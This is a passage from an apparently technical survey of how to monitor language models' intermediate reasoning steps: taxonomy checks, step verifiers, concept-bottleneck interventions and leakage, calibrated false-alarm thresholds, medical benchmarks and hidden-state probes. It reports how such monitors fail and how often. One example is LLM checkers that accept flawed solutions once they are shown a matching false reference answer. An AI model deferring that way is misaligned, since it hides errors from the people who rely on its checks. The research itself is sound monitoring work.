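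By the cost rule from the first section, the flagged answers are worth reviewing if an error costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a review. Above about 12 times, reviewing every answer is cheaper than reviewing only the flagged ones.

The 60 right answers with wrong steps are the monitor's false alarms, and the 70 wrong answers with right steps are the errors it misses. Checking steps more accurately would not reduce either number, because the table already assumes that every step is judged correctly.

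### Compatibility under a known taxonomy

A monitor can sometimes detect an error without knowing the true value for the case at hand. If every answer belongs to exactly one category, the monitor can compare the predicted category with the category of the predicted answer. If they don't match, at least one of the two predictions is wrong. Entity types allow a similar check. For example, a founding date links an organization to a date, so a model's output is inconsistent if it predicts this relation between two people.

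The check would flag CoTT's prediction for the tuberculosis abstract, where the field was medicine but the released topic, PCR, belongs to biochemistry. PCR appears to be the right topic, so this would be a false alarm. Such false alarms would be rare, because CoTT seldom gets the topic right when it gets the field wrong. The published counts don't show how many errors the check would catch.

In the invented table, all 60 right answers with a wrong step would fall outside the predicted category. Suppose that 20 of the 70 wrong answers with a right step also fall outside it, as do 30 of the 90 wrong answers with a wrong step. The check then flags 110 cases, of which 50 have a wrong answer. Its precision is 45% and its recall is 31%, compared with 60% and 56% for the check against the true value.

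The taxonomy check misses mistakes that are consistent with each other. If a model misreads a letter about heart failure as describing a lung disease and chooses pneumonia, the category and the diagnosis match. The check is also useless for a classifier like the one Kowsari and colleagues built, which chooses only among the topics of the field it has already predicted and so never produces a mismatch.

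### Right answers with wrong steps

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured how often recent models give a right answer after a false step. They gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and asked for numbered steps. Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a right answer and no false steps, 24 had a right answer but at least one false step, and 83 had a wrong answer.

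Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions. Separately, two language models debated and labelled all 237, and the lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The physicists and the models agreed in 95.6% of cases on whether the final answer was right, and in 79.3% on whether the solution contained an error. When both named a first false step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time.

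The 24 right answers with false steps arose in several ways:

- **Repair or exploration (8 solutions).** One model claimed that a quantity called the Choi rank was 1. Several steps later it calculated the correct value and continued from there.
- **A claim the answer did not need (7).** One model misdescribed the phase of a wave passing through a slab, but the question asked only about the wave's amplitude.
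- **An error that left the result unchanged (7).** One model put the same wrong factor into two sums. The factor could only be 1 or −1, so it disappeared when the sums were multiplied.
- **A failed argument with a lucky conclusion (2).** Asked whether a mute raises or lowers a violin's resonance frequency, one model argued from the amplitude instead. It answered "down", which happens to be true of the frequency as well.

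Yeadon and colleagues counted any false statement as an error, even if the model later corrected it. By this standard, flagging every solution with a false step has a precision of 83/107, or 78%. Flagging only the 83 wrong answers and the two failed arguments would raise precision to 83/85, or 98%. But a reviewer would then have to judge what role each error played, which is harder than spotting it. In the pilot study, the largest source of disagreement was how to treat exploratory reasoning.

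Earlier work on medical images found a much higher rate. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 with vision on 207 diagnostic quiz questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason to an answer. It chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for physicians who could not look anything up. Yet 35.5% of its right answers had a flaw in at least one of these steps. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of right answers, the recalled knowledge in 8.9% and the reasoning in 12.4%. In one case, the model correctly diagnosed syphilis but failed to recognize that two skin lesions seen from different angles had the same cause.

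Nine physicians graded the rationales, with one physician per question. A second physician graded the 34 internal medicine cases. Agreement between the two graders, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect), was 0.47 for the image descriptions, 0.56 for the knowledge and 0.70 for the reasoning. Across specialties, physicians who answered more of the questions correctly also found more flaws. The 35.5% therefore depends partly on who did the grading, and physicians with more expertise might have found more flaws.

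The table compares these two studies with CoTT. The first three numeric columns are percentages of all cases, and precision assumes that a monitor flags every wrong step.

| Study | Step checked | Both right | Right answer, wrong step | Wrong answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTT | Field of an abstract | 82.6 | 0.2 | 17.2 | 98% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Every step of a solution | 54.9 | 10.1 | 35.0 | 78% |
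| Jin and colleagues | Three parts of a rationale | 52.7 | 29.0 | 18.4 | At most 39% |

The last precision is an upper limit because it assumes that every wrong answer in Jin and colleagues' study had a flawed rationale. CoTT predicts a single field, but a written rationale contains many statements, some of which have little to do with the answer. A monitor that flags any flaw in the rationale will therefore flag many more correct answers.

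In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) labelled individual steps for factual errors. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 26.0% of 4,348 steps were false in the training set, 36.4% of 1,483 on held-out medical exam questions, and 22.1% of 4,257 on biology questions. A GPT model assigned the labels, and two graduate students split the work of checking them. They reviewed every solution with a wrong final answer and a sample of about 400 steps from solutions with right answers. The labels in that sample were more than 95% accurate.

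Zhao and colleagues don't report how often false steps led to right answers, but their totals suggest that this was common. The medical exam set had 300 questions and 539 false steps. In the paper's tests on 300 such questions, the model got 129 wrong without outside help. If all the false steps were in those 129 solutions, and the solutions were of average length, about 85% of their steps would be false, which seems too high. In the paper's worked example, about blood flow in the leg veins, the model chose the wrong answer after four correct steps and three false ones.

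### Wrong answers with right steps

Checking every step of a complete solution should catch every wrong answer, because the step that states a wrong answer is false. In Yeadon and colleagues' study, all 83 wrong answers came with a false step. A monitor that checks only one step, or only the facts, can miss where the reasoning goes wrong.

Strasser, Anschuetz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, had two doctors and a final-year medical student read the explanations that two older models gave for their wrong answers to practice questions for the Swiss medical licensing exam. With English prompts, the facts were correct but the conclusion did not follow in 9 of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 13 errors and 5 of GPT-4o's 12. Checking the anatomical facts would not have caught Claude's error on a question about a boy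 who had cut his finger and could no longer bend either of its two outer joints. Claude correctly explained that a separate tendon bends each joint and that both must be impaired, but then answered that only one tendon had been cut.

The rule for labelling steps can also hide an error. Zhao and colleagues label a step wrong if it repeats an earlier false claim, but not if it draws a valid inference from that claim. A monitor that checked only the later inference would not flag it, even if the conclusion did not apply to the patient.

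The longer a solution is, the more chances there are for an error outside the checked step. Gao and colleagues split instructors' solutions into short questions with checkable answers, about eleven per problem. On problems it had failed, Gemini 3 Flash typically got 80–90% of the individual steps right when given the correct earlier steps. If each of ten steps independently has a 90% chance of being right, all ten are right only 35% of the time, so one correct step is weak evidence that the whole solution is correct.

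Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, compared reasoning with a full expert rationale. Their benchmark, MedThink-Bench, contains 500 difficult medical questions. Two physicians independently wrote out the reasoning for each question, and a third settled disagreements. Ten medical experts then graded the models' reasoning with the score

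reasoning score = required steps present in the rationale / all required steps

The twelve models' reasoning scores ranged from 0.453 to 0.759. MedGemma-27B had the highest score but answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly, while OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, 69.2%. Even if all of MedGemma's right answers included every required step, its wrong answers must have included at least 61% of the required steps on average. Across the models, the average correlation between the experts' reasoning scores and accuracy was only moderate, at 0.436.

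The score measures how complete a rationale is, so a brief one can score poorly without containing anything false. A rationale can also include every required step and still contain a false claim elsewhere. A low score is therefore a less direct sign of a wrong answer than an identified false step.

When a language model graded the reasoning with access to the reference rationale, its scores had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.87 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.01 to 0.27 without the rationale. Without it, the grader also gave every model an average score above 0.82. The grading took experts about 62 hours and GPT-4o-mini 52 minutes.

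### Correcting a step and recomputing the answer

If someone knows the true value of a step, they can also replace the wrong value and see whether the answer changes. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) designed a type of classifier for this in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The classifier has two parts:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first part of the model, g, predicts a list of named concepts ĉ from an image x. The second, f, predicts the label ŷ from the concepts alone. In one task, the model used ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to grade arthritis in knee x-rays. In another, it identified bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

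A radiologist who sees that the model has misjudged the bone spurs can enter the right value and rerun f. Researchers call this an intervention. Koh and colleagues found that correcting mistaken concepts significantly improved accuracy.

Intervention also helps separate the cases in the bottom row of the four-way table. If the label stays the same after the correction, the mistake didn't affect the label, and a reviewer may not need to withhold the answer. If the label changes, the original prediction depended on the mistake. A monitor that only compares the step with its true value can't distinguish these cases.

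A correct intermediate value can help a language model too. Gao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash one step from the instructor's solution and asked for the final answer. The model improved nearly as much when it received both the step's question and its answer as when it received a long series of step questions without answers. The question alone helped much less, so the model seemed to lack the correct value more than a plan for finding it.

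How well a correction works depends on the source of the facts behind it. Zhao and colleagues used a trained detector to mark steps as false, then gave the model relevant facts and had it redo those steps. On medical exam questions, accuracy rose from 57.0% to as much as 81.7%. But GPT-5.1 had written those facts with access to the correct answers, and although the researchers removed explicit clues, a hospital would not have facts prepared this way. With public medical textbooks as the source, the same method lowered accuracy on 500 case-based questions from 51.4% to 47.6%. With a better-matched public reference and a revised search method, accuracy on 600 other questions rose from 61.7% to 63.5%.

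### Information that leaks past the step

An intervention is informative only if the label depends on the named concepts, but in many concept models the label also depends on other information. Suppose two bird species both have red wings, and the model gives "red wing" a value of 0.6 for species A and 0.9 for species B. Both values mean "red", but the label predictor f can use the difference between them to identify the species. If a user correctly confirms that a species A bird has red wings, the value becomes 1.0, which is closer to species B's value, and f predicts the wrong species.

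Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the label as

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The predicted value Ĉᵢ of a concept reveals more about the label Y than the true value Cᵢ does. A predicted value can also carry information about other concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) raised this problem soon after concept bottleneck models appeared.

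Accuracy higher than the true concepts allow is one sign of leakage. If two equally common species have identical listed attributes, a classifier that uses only the true attributes can tell them apart at most half the time. A model that does so 80% of the time must be using other information. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the excess over the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. The measure does not apply to models with a deliberate side channel, which may legitimately exceed that limit.

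Leakage weakens the monitor because the named steps can all be correct while the label depends on information that nobody has checked. One remedy is to reduce each concept to yes or no before predicting the label. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as a makeshift limit on the information that gets through. But in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models that used yes-or-no concepts started out much less accurate than the paper's own models and improved more slowly when users corrected only a few concepts, though they eventually reached high accuracy.

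Some leakage is useful, because a list of concepts seldom contains everything that matters for the label. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that leakage is harmless under two conditions. The extra channel must hold the relevant information that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept must stay in that concept's own value. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, proved that these conditions are not enough. They defined the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

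harm(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

where R(S) is the average loss after the correction and R(∅) the loss before it. They constructed cases in which the second condition holds exactly and the first almost exactly, yet the harm is as large as one likes. The label predictor learns from predicted concepts, mistakes included, in combination with the extra channel. Correcting a concept while leaving that channel unchanged can create a combination that the predictor handles badly.

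Verghese and colleagues then trained models on bird photographs, using 80 sets of 50 concepts, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. They trained one group of models to do well once every concept was correct. Correcting all 50 concepts helped these models on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss rose above its starting point at some stage. Most of the increases were small. Adding a training penalty for corrections that raise the loss reduced the share to 51.4% and made the worst increases much smaller, with almost no change in accuracy. This matters for monitoring because a busy reviewer will usually correct only a few steps.

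CoTT also has a side channel, because the model still has access to the abstract when it predicts the topic from the field. An ordinary language model has one as well, because it still has access to the question when it answers after a chain of thought. In both cases, a correct intermediate step doesn't show that the answer came from that step.

### Errors in the true values

The recorded value of a step can be wrong. Suppose the person or program judging the steps in the four-way table makes a mistake in 5% of cases, at random. The monitor then flags 185 cases instead of 150, and its precision falls from 60% to 48%. The error rate among released answers rises only from 8.2% to 8.7%. Random mistakes cause many more false alarms because most steps are right, so most of the mistakes mark a right step as wrong.

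A 5% error rate in the labels is realistic. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), a person checked 180 solutions in which a language model had marked the first false step. All 180 contained an error, but the person agreed with the model about its location in 93.9% of cases. Six annotators in Yeadon and colleagues' pilot study agreed in 86% of pairwise comparisons on whether a solution had an error, but in only 43% on where the first one was. Labels are therefore more reliable for a monitor that only detects whether a solution contains a false step than for one that locates the exact step.

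Some labels describe a category instead of the individual case. In the bird data, every photograph of a species has the same recorded attributes. If a branch hides the wing, the "true" wing colour is still the one recorded for the species, so the check may flag a wrong answer about a colour that the photograph doesn't show.

The answers used to judge the monitor can be wrong too. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically unsound reference answers. Strasser and colleagues found three questions whose official answers were ambiguous given current medical knowledge. One asked which extra vaccination a four-year-old needed, but it relied on a Swiss vaccination schedule from before 2023 and no longer had a right answer. GPT-4o correctly pointed out that the child should already have had the vaccine in the official answer, then gave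 an unsound reason for choosing a different one.

A wrong reference answer does further damage if the checker can see it. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight language models to look for false steps, with and without the correct final answer. Seeing the answer raised the models' average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to catching flawed solutions and passing sound ones, from 0.637 to 0.796. The models caught more of the flawed solutions that had wrong answers, but there was no evidence that they caught more of those that had right answers. Comparing only the final answers with the reference would have scored 0.888.

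The researchers then gave seven of the models a false reference answer that matched the solution's own wrong conclusion. The models flagged these solutions 39 percentage points less often than when they had no reference answer. In 177 cases, a model had found the exact first false step without a reference answer, but it accepted the solution in 98 of those cases when given the false one. When a sound solution conflicted with a false reference answer, the models flagged it much more often and usually blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning.

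The models located the first false step most often when they judged the steps, then saw the correct answer and could revise their judgments. They succeeded on 41.8% of flawed solutions this way, compared with 37.9% when they had the answer from the start and 26.1% when they never saw it.

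## Estimating step correctness when the true value is unknown

In live use, the true value of an intermediate step is usually unknown, so a monitor has to estimate whether the step is correct. It can judge the text of the step, usually with a second model, or look for signs of error inside the model that wrote it. Correct final labels often follow wrong steps, so a method that detects wrong steps must also be tested on whether it detects wrong final labels.

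### How a step verifier learns

A step verifier, usually called a process reward model, scores how likely each step in a chain is to be correct. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe a typical way to build one in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They sampled six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 mathematics problems and split each solution into steps at blank lines. To label a step, they had a language model finish the solution eight times from that point. A hard label counts the step as correct if any of the eight attempts reaches the known answer, and a soft label is the share of attempts that reach it. They discarded everything after the first step labelled wrong.

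The verifier itself starts as an ordinary language model. The researchers replaced the part that predicts the next word with a small network that outputs one number, s, at the end of each step. With hard labels, training reduces the loss

−[z log s + (1 − z) log(1 − s)]

where z is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. With soft labels, it reduces the squared difference between s and the label.

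Finishing every solution eight times from every step takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes using binary search to find the first wrong step in solutions with a wrong answer. The search tests the middle step, then the middle of the half that must contain the first error, and so on. A 16-step solution needs about four tests instead of 16.

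Labels made this way measure how likely a step is to lead to a correct answer more than whether the step itself is correct, since a strong model can recover from a wrong step and a weak one can fail after a correct step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained verifiers on labels from three sources and compared the results. They tested the verifiers on ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which people marked the first error, and on picking the best of eight solutions to new problems.

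| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | ProcessBench score | Accuracy of the picked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The verifier that was best at finding bad steps was the worst at picking right answers. The differences in the last column are small, but all three verifiers did worse than a simple majority vote among the same eight solutions (66.2%). The researchers also found that existing verifiers often gave their lowest score to the step that states the final answer. Such a verifier may still be useful for flagging wrong answers, but its low score is weak evidence about the reasoning that led to them.

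### Combining step scores

To flag a final label, a monitor has to turn the step scores into one number for the chain. The usual choices are the minimum and the product. Here are three invented chains:

| Chain | Minimum | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Thirty steps at 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

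The product ranks the third chain lowest only because it is long, even though none of its steps looks doubtful. The minimum ranks the second chain lowest, but one step wrongly given a low score is enough to make a sound solution look unreliable. For that reason, *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which used step scores to select training examples, got better results from the mean. The minimum may still be better for monitoring, because one false step can ruin an answer and averaging reduces that step's effect on the score.

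A third rule reports the first step that scores below a threshold, so a reviewer knows where to start reading. It flags the same chains as applying that threshold to the minimum step score, because the minimum is below the threshold exactly when at least one step is.

Step scores can also weight a vote among solutions. In *SCAN* (2025), giving each solution a vote in proportion to its lowest step score worked better than picking the solution whose lowest score was highest.

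### False alarms over long chains

If a verifier wrongly flags a share f of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent, it flags a flawless chain of n steps with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a checker wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, its errors are independent, and a chain is flagged if any of its steps is. The checker will then flag 40% of flawless ten-step chains and 79% of flawless thirty-step chains. To flag only 5% of flawless ten-step chains, it would have to wrongly flag only about 0.5% of correct steps.

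Real mistakes are seldom independent, so it is safer to set the threshold on whole chains. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, define a false alarm as a flag at any point in a chain whose final answer is right, and require

P(Mₜ > c for some step t | answer right) ≤ α

Here Mₜ measures suspicion after step t, c is the threshold, and α is the limit that the user chooses. To find c, they take past chains with right answers, note the highest suspicion that each one reached, and place c so that only a share α of such chains should exceed it, with a margin for sampling error. For an α of 5% and 95% confidence in the limit, this takes at least 59 right chains. Mₜ is a ratio:

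Mₜ = p(scores so far | answer wrong) / p(scores so far | answer right)

They estimate it with a simple classifier, and a few hundred chains were enough in their tests.

Applying a fixed threshold to the raw scores can push false alarms well above the limit α. On HotpotQA with α at 40%, flagging a chain whenever its score fell below 0.40 caught 84% of wrong answers but also flagged 60% of right ones. *E-valuator* caught 78% of wrong answers and flagged 31% of right ones. If 20% of answers were wrong, the raw rule would have a coverage of 35% and a selective risk of 9.1%, compared with 60% and 7.4% for *E-valuator*. Recalibrating the scores at each step did not keep false alarms within the limit, because a score that is right on average at each step can still fall below the threshold at some point in most chains.

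Sadhuka and colleagues fit their method to right and wrong final answers, so their results are directly relevant to monitoring labels. Two of their six datasets, MedQA and MMLU-Pro, contain multiple-choice questions. However, the limit holds only for cases that resemble the past chains, and a weak verifier still catches few errors.

Shortening the chain also reduces false alarms. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to condense each long chain into the steps that lead to the answer, leaving out abandoned attempts and repeated calculations. A verifier then checks the summary for the first wrong step. However, the summary may omit or correct a mistake that affected the answer.

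### MedPRMBench

Most step verifiers are trained on mathematics. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a large test of medical reasoning built from seven existing question sets. It has 6,500 questions, each with one sound reasoning chain and one corrupted chain, and 113,910 labelled steps.

To make a corrupted chain, models first mapped which evidence in the sound chain supports which conclusion and marked the steps that matter for safety. A language model then rewrote the chain to introduce one of 14 types of error at a chosen step. It might replace a medical fact, change a number, ignore something about the patient, remove a safety check or delete a step that later ones need. Some chains combine two or three types. A program compared the texts to confirm which steps had changed, and 86 physicians reviewed the results. Physicians independently labelled 1,000 questions twice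 and agreed on 84.7% of steps (Cohen's kappa 0.69).

The researchers accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models agreed with it, and dropped 1,600 questions whose corrections failed this vote. This probably removed some of the cases that are hardest for models to judge.

The benchmark counts false facts, bad logic, missing prerequisites, conflicts with the patient's description, redundant steps and unwarranted confidence as errors. Many of these errors don't make the final answer wrong. In one chain, the model invents a test result for AFP, a tumour marker, and uses it in later steps, but still correctly diagnoses immature teratoma.

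PRMScore, the main measure, is the average of the F1 scores for wrong steps and right steps. All figures are percentages and come from the corrupted chains.

| Model | PRMScore | Wrong steps caught | Right steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B trained on MedPRMBench | 86.6 | 75.7 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4 | 79.0 | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7 | 82.5 | 69.1 |
| Med-PRM-Reward v1.0 | 56.1 | 83.8 | 39.9 |
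| Meditron3-8B | 46.8 | 9.7 | 96.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 39.0 | 85.7 | 15.9 |

GPT-5.4 catches more wrong steps than the trained verifier but rejects a quarter of the right ones. Part of the trained verifier's lead must come from its training on 6,870 other questions corrupted by the same procedure, which the general models did not have. Omissions are harder to detect than altered numbers. The verifier caught 97.5% of altered numbers but only 68.8% of missing safety checks and 53.4% of missing prerequisites.

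The trained verifier's false alarms also depart far from the independence formula. It rejects 4.8% of correct steps in corrupted chains. If false alarms were independent, that rate would lead it to flag about a third of the sound chains, which average 8.4 steps, but it flagged only 2.0% of them. Most of its false alarms are in chains that contain an error, where flagging the whole chain is correct.

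Zheng and colleagues also tested the verifier on final answers, using natural chains from three small open models. Each model answered each multiple-choice question in MedQA and MedMCQA 64 times, and each chain's score was its lowest step score. Weighting the votes by this score raised accuracy in all six pairings of model and dataset, but only by 0.24 to 1.10 points, and only the largest gain was statistically significant after correction for the six comparisons. Picking the best-scoring chain did worse than an unweighted vote in five of the six pairings. As with prefix consistency, these results measure how well the score helps choose among answers to one question, not how well it flags wrong answers, but such small gains give little reason to expect it to flag them well.

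### Planted and natural errors

About a third of the steps in MedPRMBench's corrupted chains are wrong. Physicians or models have found a similar share of wrong steps in the work of some small models. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, which lowers precision, the share of flagged steps that are actually wrong. GPT-5.4's precision is 62% when 34% of all steps are wrong. If only 5% were wrong, and GPT-5.4 still flagged wrong and correct steps at the same rates, its precision would be 14%.

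Planted errors may also look different from natural ones, because a sentence that a model inserts into someone else's argument can clash with the text around it. A verifier could then learn to spot the edit instead of the medical mistake. The trained verifier caught 81% of wrong steps in chains that began as expert writing and 69% in chains that began as model output. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as evidence that it does more than recognize corrupted generated text. Another possible explanation is that a model's edits stand out more in human prose. Either way, the 69% figure is the better guide to how the verifier would perform on a model's own reasoning.

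Some evidence suggests that the verifier learned more than traces of editing. Without further training, it scored 55.3 on ProcessBench, which contains natural errors in mathematical reasoning, up from 10.8 before training on MedPRMBench. But it caught only 53% of the ProcessBench errors. Transfer in the other direction was worse, with the best mathematical verifier catching 32% of the wrong steps in MedPRMBench.

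The errors that strong models make naturally are harder to catch than the errors in older tests. Wu and colleagues had experts annotate solutions sampled from leading models and kept 2,200 of them as a test set called OPV-Bench. The table gives F1 scores for deciding whether a solution is sound without a reference answer.

| Verifier | ProcessBench | OPV-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| OPV-32B | 93.8 | 83.1 |
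| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 92.9 | 76.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.8 | 70.4 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to subtler mistakes by models that reason at length, and partly to harder problems, including proofs. Using their verifier, they also estimate that 7.0% of the solutions in a widely used training set reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. These findings are all from mathematics. For medicine, Zheng and colleagues say that researchers would need a set of natural errors annotated by physicians to test whether scores on planted errors predict the detection of real ones.

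### Judging open-ended reasoning without a reference

*Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, July 2026) describes a small dataset of that kind. A 4-billion-parameter model recommended the next step in 40 real paediatric urology cases, and two physicians labelled the 305 segments of its reasoning. Segments that were wrong, hedged or only partly true counted as problems.

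The paper proposes a way to audit such reasoning without a reference answer. A language model judges only whether one or more earlier segments entail a later one, weakly support it, contradict it or have no bearing on it. A fixed search procedure then works backwards from each segment. The segment counts as supported if at least one set of premises supports it and every premise in that set traces back, in the same way, to the case description. It is unsupported if it has possible premises but no set of them traces fully back to the case description, and an orphan if it has no premises.

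In one case, the patient had a mild varicocele (enlarged veins in the scrotum) and a narrowed urethral opening. The model recommended reassurance and no further imaging, which the physician considered misdirected. The audit marked the recommendation as unsupported because it relied on claims with no link to the case, including one that the discomfort would go away by itself.

Kohli and colleagues compared the audit with asking models directly whether each segment was trustworthy. They measured balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of sound segments accepted and the share of problem segments flagged. The best version of the audit scored 0.577, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4-mini (0.568) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.560), and far ahead of GPT-OSS-120B (0.340), the model that supplied the audit's local judgments.

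The audit looks less useful by the measures that matter for a monitor. The published rates imply that 160 segments were sound and 145 were not, which gives these results in percent:

| Method | Coverage | Selective risk | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100 | 48 | – | – |
| Audit with GPT-OSS-120B | 45 | 38 | 55 | 64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B asked directly | 88 | 43 | 79 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4-mini asked directly | 70 | 38 | 68 | 43 |
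| Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked directly | 75 | 37 | 79 | 41 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepts far more segments than the audit, and the segments it accepts are about as reliable as those the audit accepts. The audit catches the most problems, but it does so by flagging more than half of all segments, and its precision is only a little above the 48% that random flagging would achieve.

The audit's many false alarms are understandable because it measures whether the reasoning supports a claim, and a true medical fact that the model draws from general knowledge may have no premise in the text. A false claim can also count as supported if it follows from an earlier mistake. *LCoT-GV* (2026) builds a similar graph for longer chains but labels the links with dedicated entailment models instead of a general language model. Kohli and colleagues scored only segments, so their results don't show how often a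 poorly supported chain ends in a bad recommendation.

### Probes on hidden states

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from those numbers. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether an intermediate answer is correct.

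To train a probe that estimates whether a model's intermediate answers are correct, one study split long chains of thought wherever the model changed course, at words such as "wait" or "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted the answer reached in each part and compared it with the true one. The probe, a two-layer network, took the model's last-layer hidden state at the end of each part and output the probability that the answer was correct. In many cases, a linear classifier did just as well.

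The table gives the AUROC of probes on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open reasoning model. The first three datasets cover mathematics, and KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic questions.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes trained on school mathematics work well on competition mathematics, and vice versa. On the multiple-choice questions, even the probe trained on them is weak, and the one trained on GSM8K performs close to chance. Calibration transfers less well than ranking. The KnowLogic probe ranked AIME answers well, but its calibration error rose from 0.07 to 0.31, so a threshold set on one task could be much too high or too low for another.

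Each intermediate answer is an attempt at the whole problem, so the probe comes closer to detecting wrong final labels than a single-step verifier does. However, the AUROC pools several answers per question, whereas a monitor would judge only the last one. The signal was also much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was not trained in long reasoning.

*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that estimates how likely an individual reasoning step is to be correct. The probe takes either the hidden states from every layer or the attention weights together with the scores of the most likely next tokens. A small transformer processes these features, averages them over the step and outputs the probability. The probe has fewer than 10 million parameters, while the larger step verifiers in the comparison have 7 or 8 billion.

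The researchers sampled about 32,000 solutions to mathematics problems for training. A language model that could see the correct answers labelled the steps, and it could be the same model that wrote them. The table gives the AUC-PR for detecting wrong steps by Qwen3-8B. Random guessing would get an AUC-PR about equal to the share of steps that are wrong.

| Task | Random | Model's own probability | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | ReProbe |
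|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Calendar planning | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| ScienceQA (multiple choice) | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

A probe trained only on mathematics found wrong steps in other subjects, but it has to be retrained for each model. The test labels are a weak point because DeepSeek-R1, which produced them, was wrong about 10% of the time outside mathematics.

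The effect of better step detection on answer accuracy depended on the model. When the probe picked the best of ten chains from Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 95.8% on ScienceQA, compared with 92.5% for a majority vote, and 88.1% on StrategyQA, compared with 86.6%. With Qwen3-1.7B reasoning at length, the probe found wrong steps on ScienceQA better than any of the step verifiers, but the answers it picked were right only 45.9% of the time, compared with 48.3% for a single chain and 59.7% for picking by the model's own probability.

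### Agreement between layers

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, skip the steps and examine the final answer. A model normally turns only its last layer's hidden state into a prediction, but one can apply the same conversion to earlier layers and see what each would have answered. If the model has L layers and layer ℓ predicts ŷ(ℓ), the measure is

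internal consistency = (1/(L − 1)) Σ 1[ŷ(ℓ) = ŷ(L)]

with the sum over all layers before the last. It requires no training apart from an adjustment for layers that lean towards one answer whatever the question. In one logic puzzle, a chain that correctly ended in "false" scored 0.875, and a chain that took a wrong turn and ended in "true" scored 0.656.

The test used Llama 2 and Mistral models on four classification tasks, all with true-or-false answers. Wrong answers after a chain of thought typically had lower consistency. The researchers then weighted each of 40 votes by its consistency. They report gains of 1.8 to 4.9 points over a single chain, but average accuracy rose by only 0.6 to 1.7 points over an unweighted vote, and by 0.2 to 1.2 points over weighting by the gap between the two most likely answers. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the simpler gap weighting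 was more accurate for the largest model (82.6% against 81.7%).

Some layers are more informative than others. Layer weights learned on one logic task worked as well on average as weights learned separately for each task, so they transferred better than most trained probes do.

### Circuit-based verification

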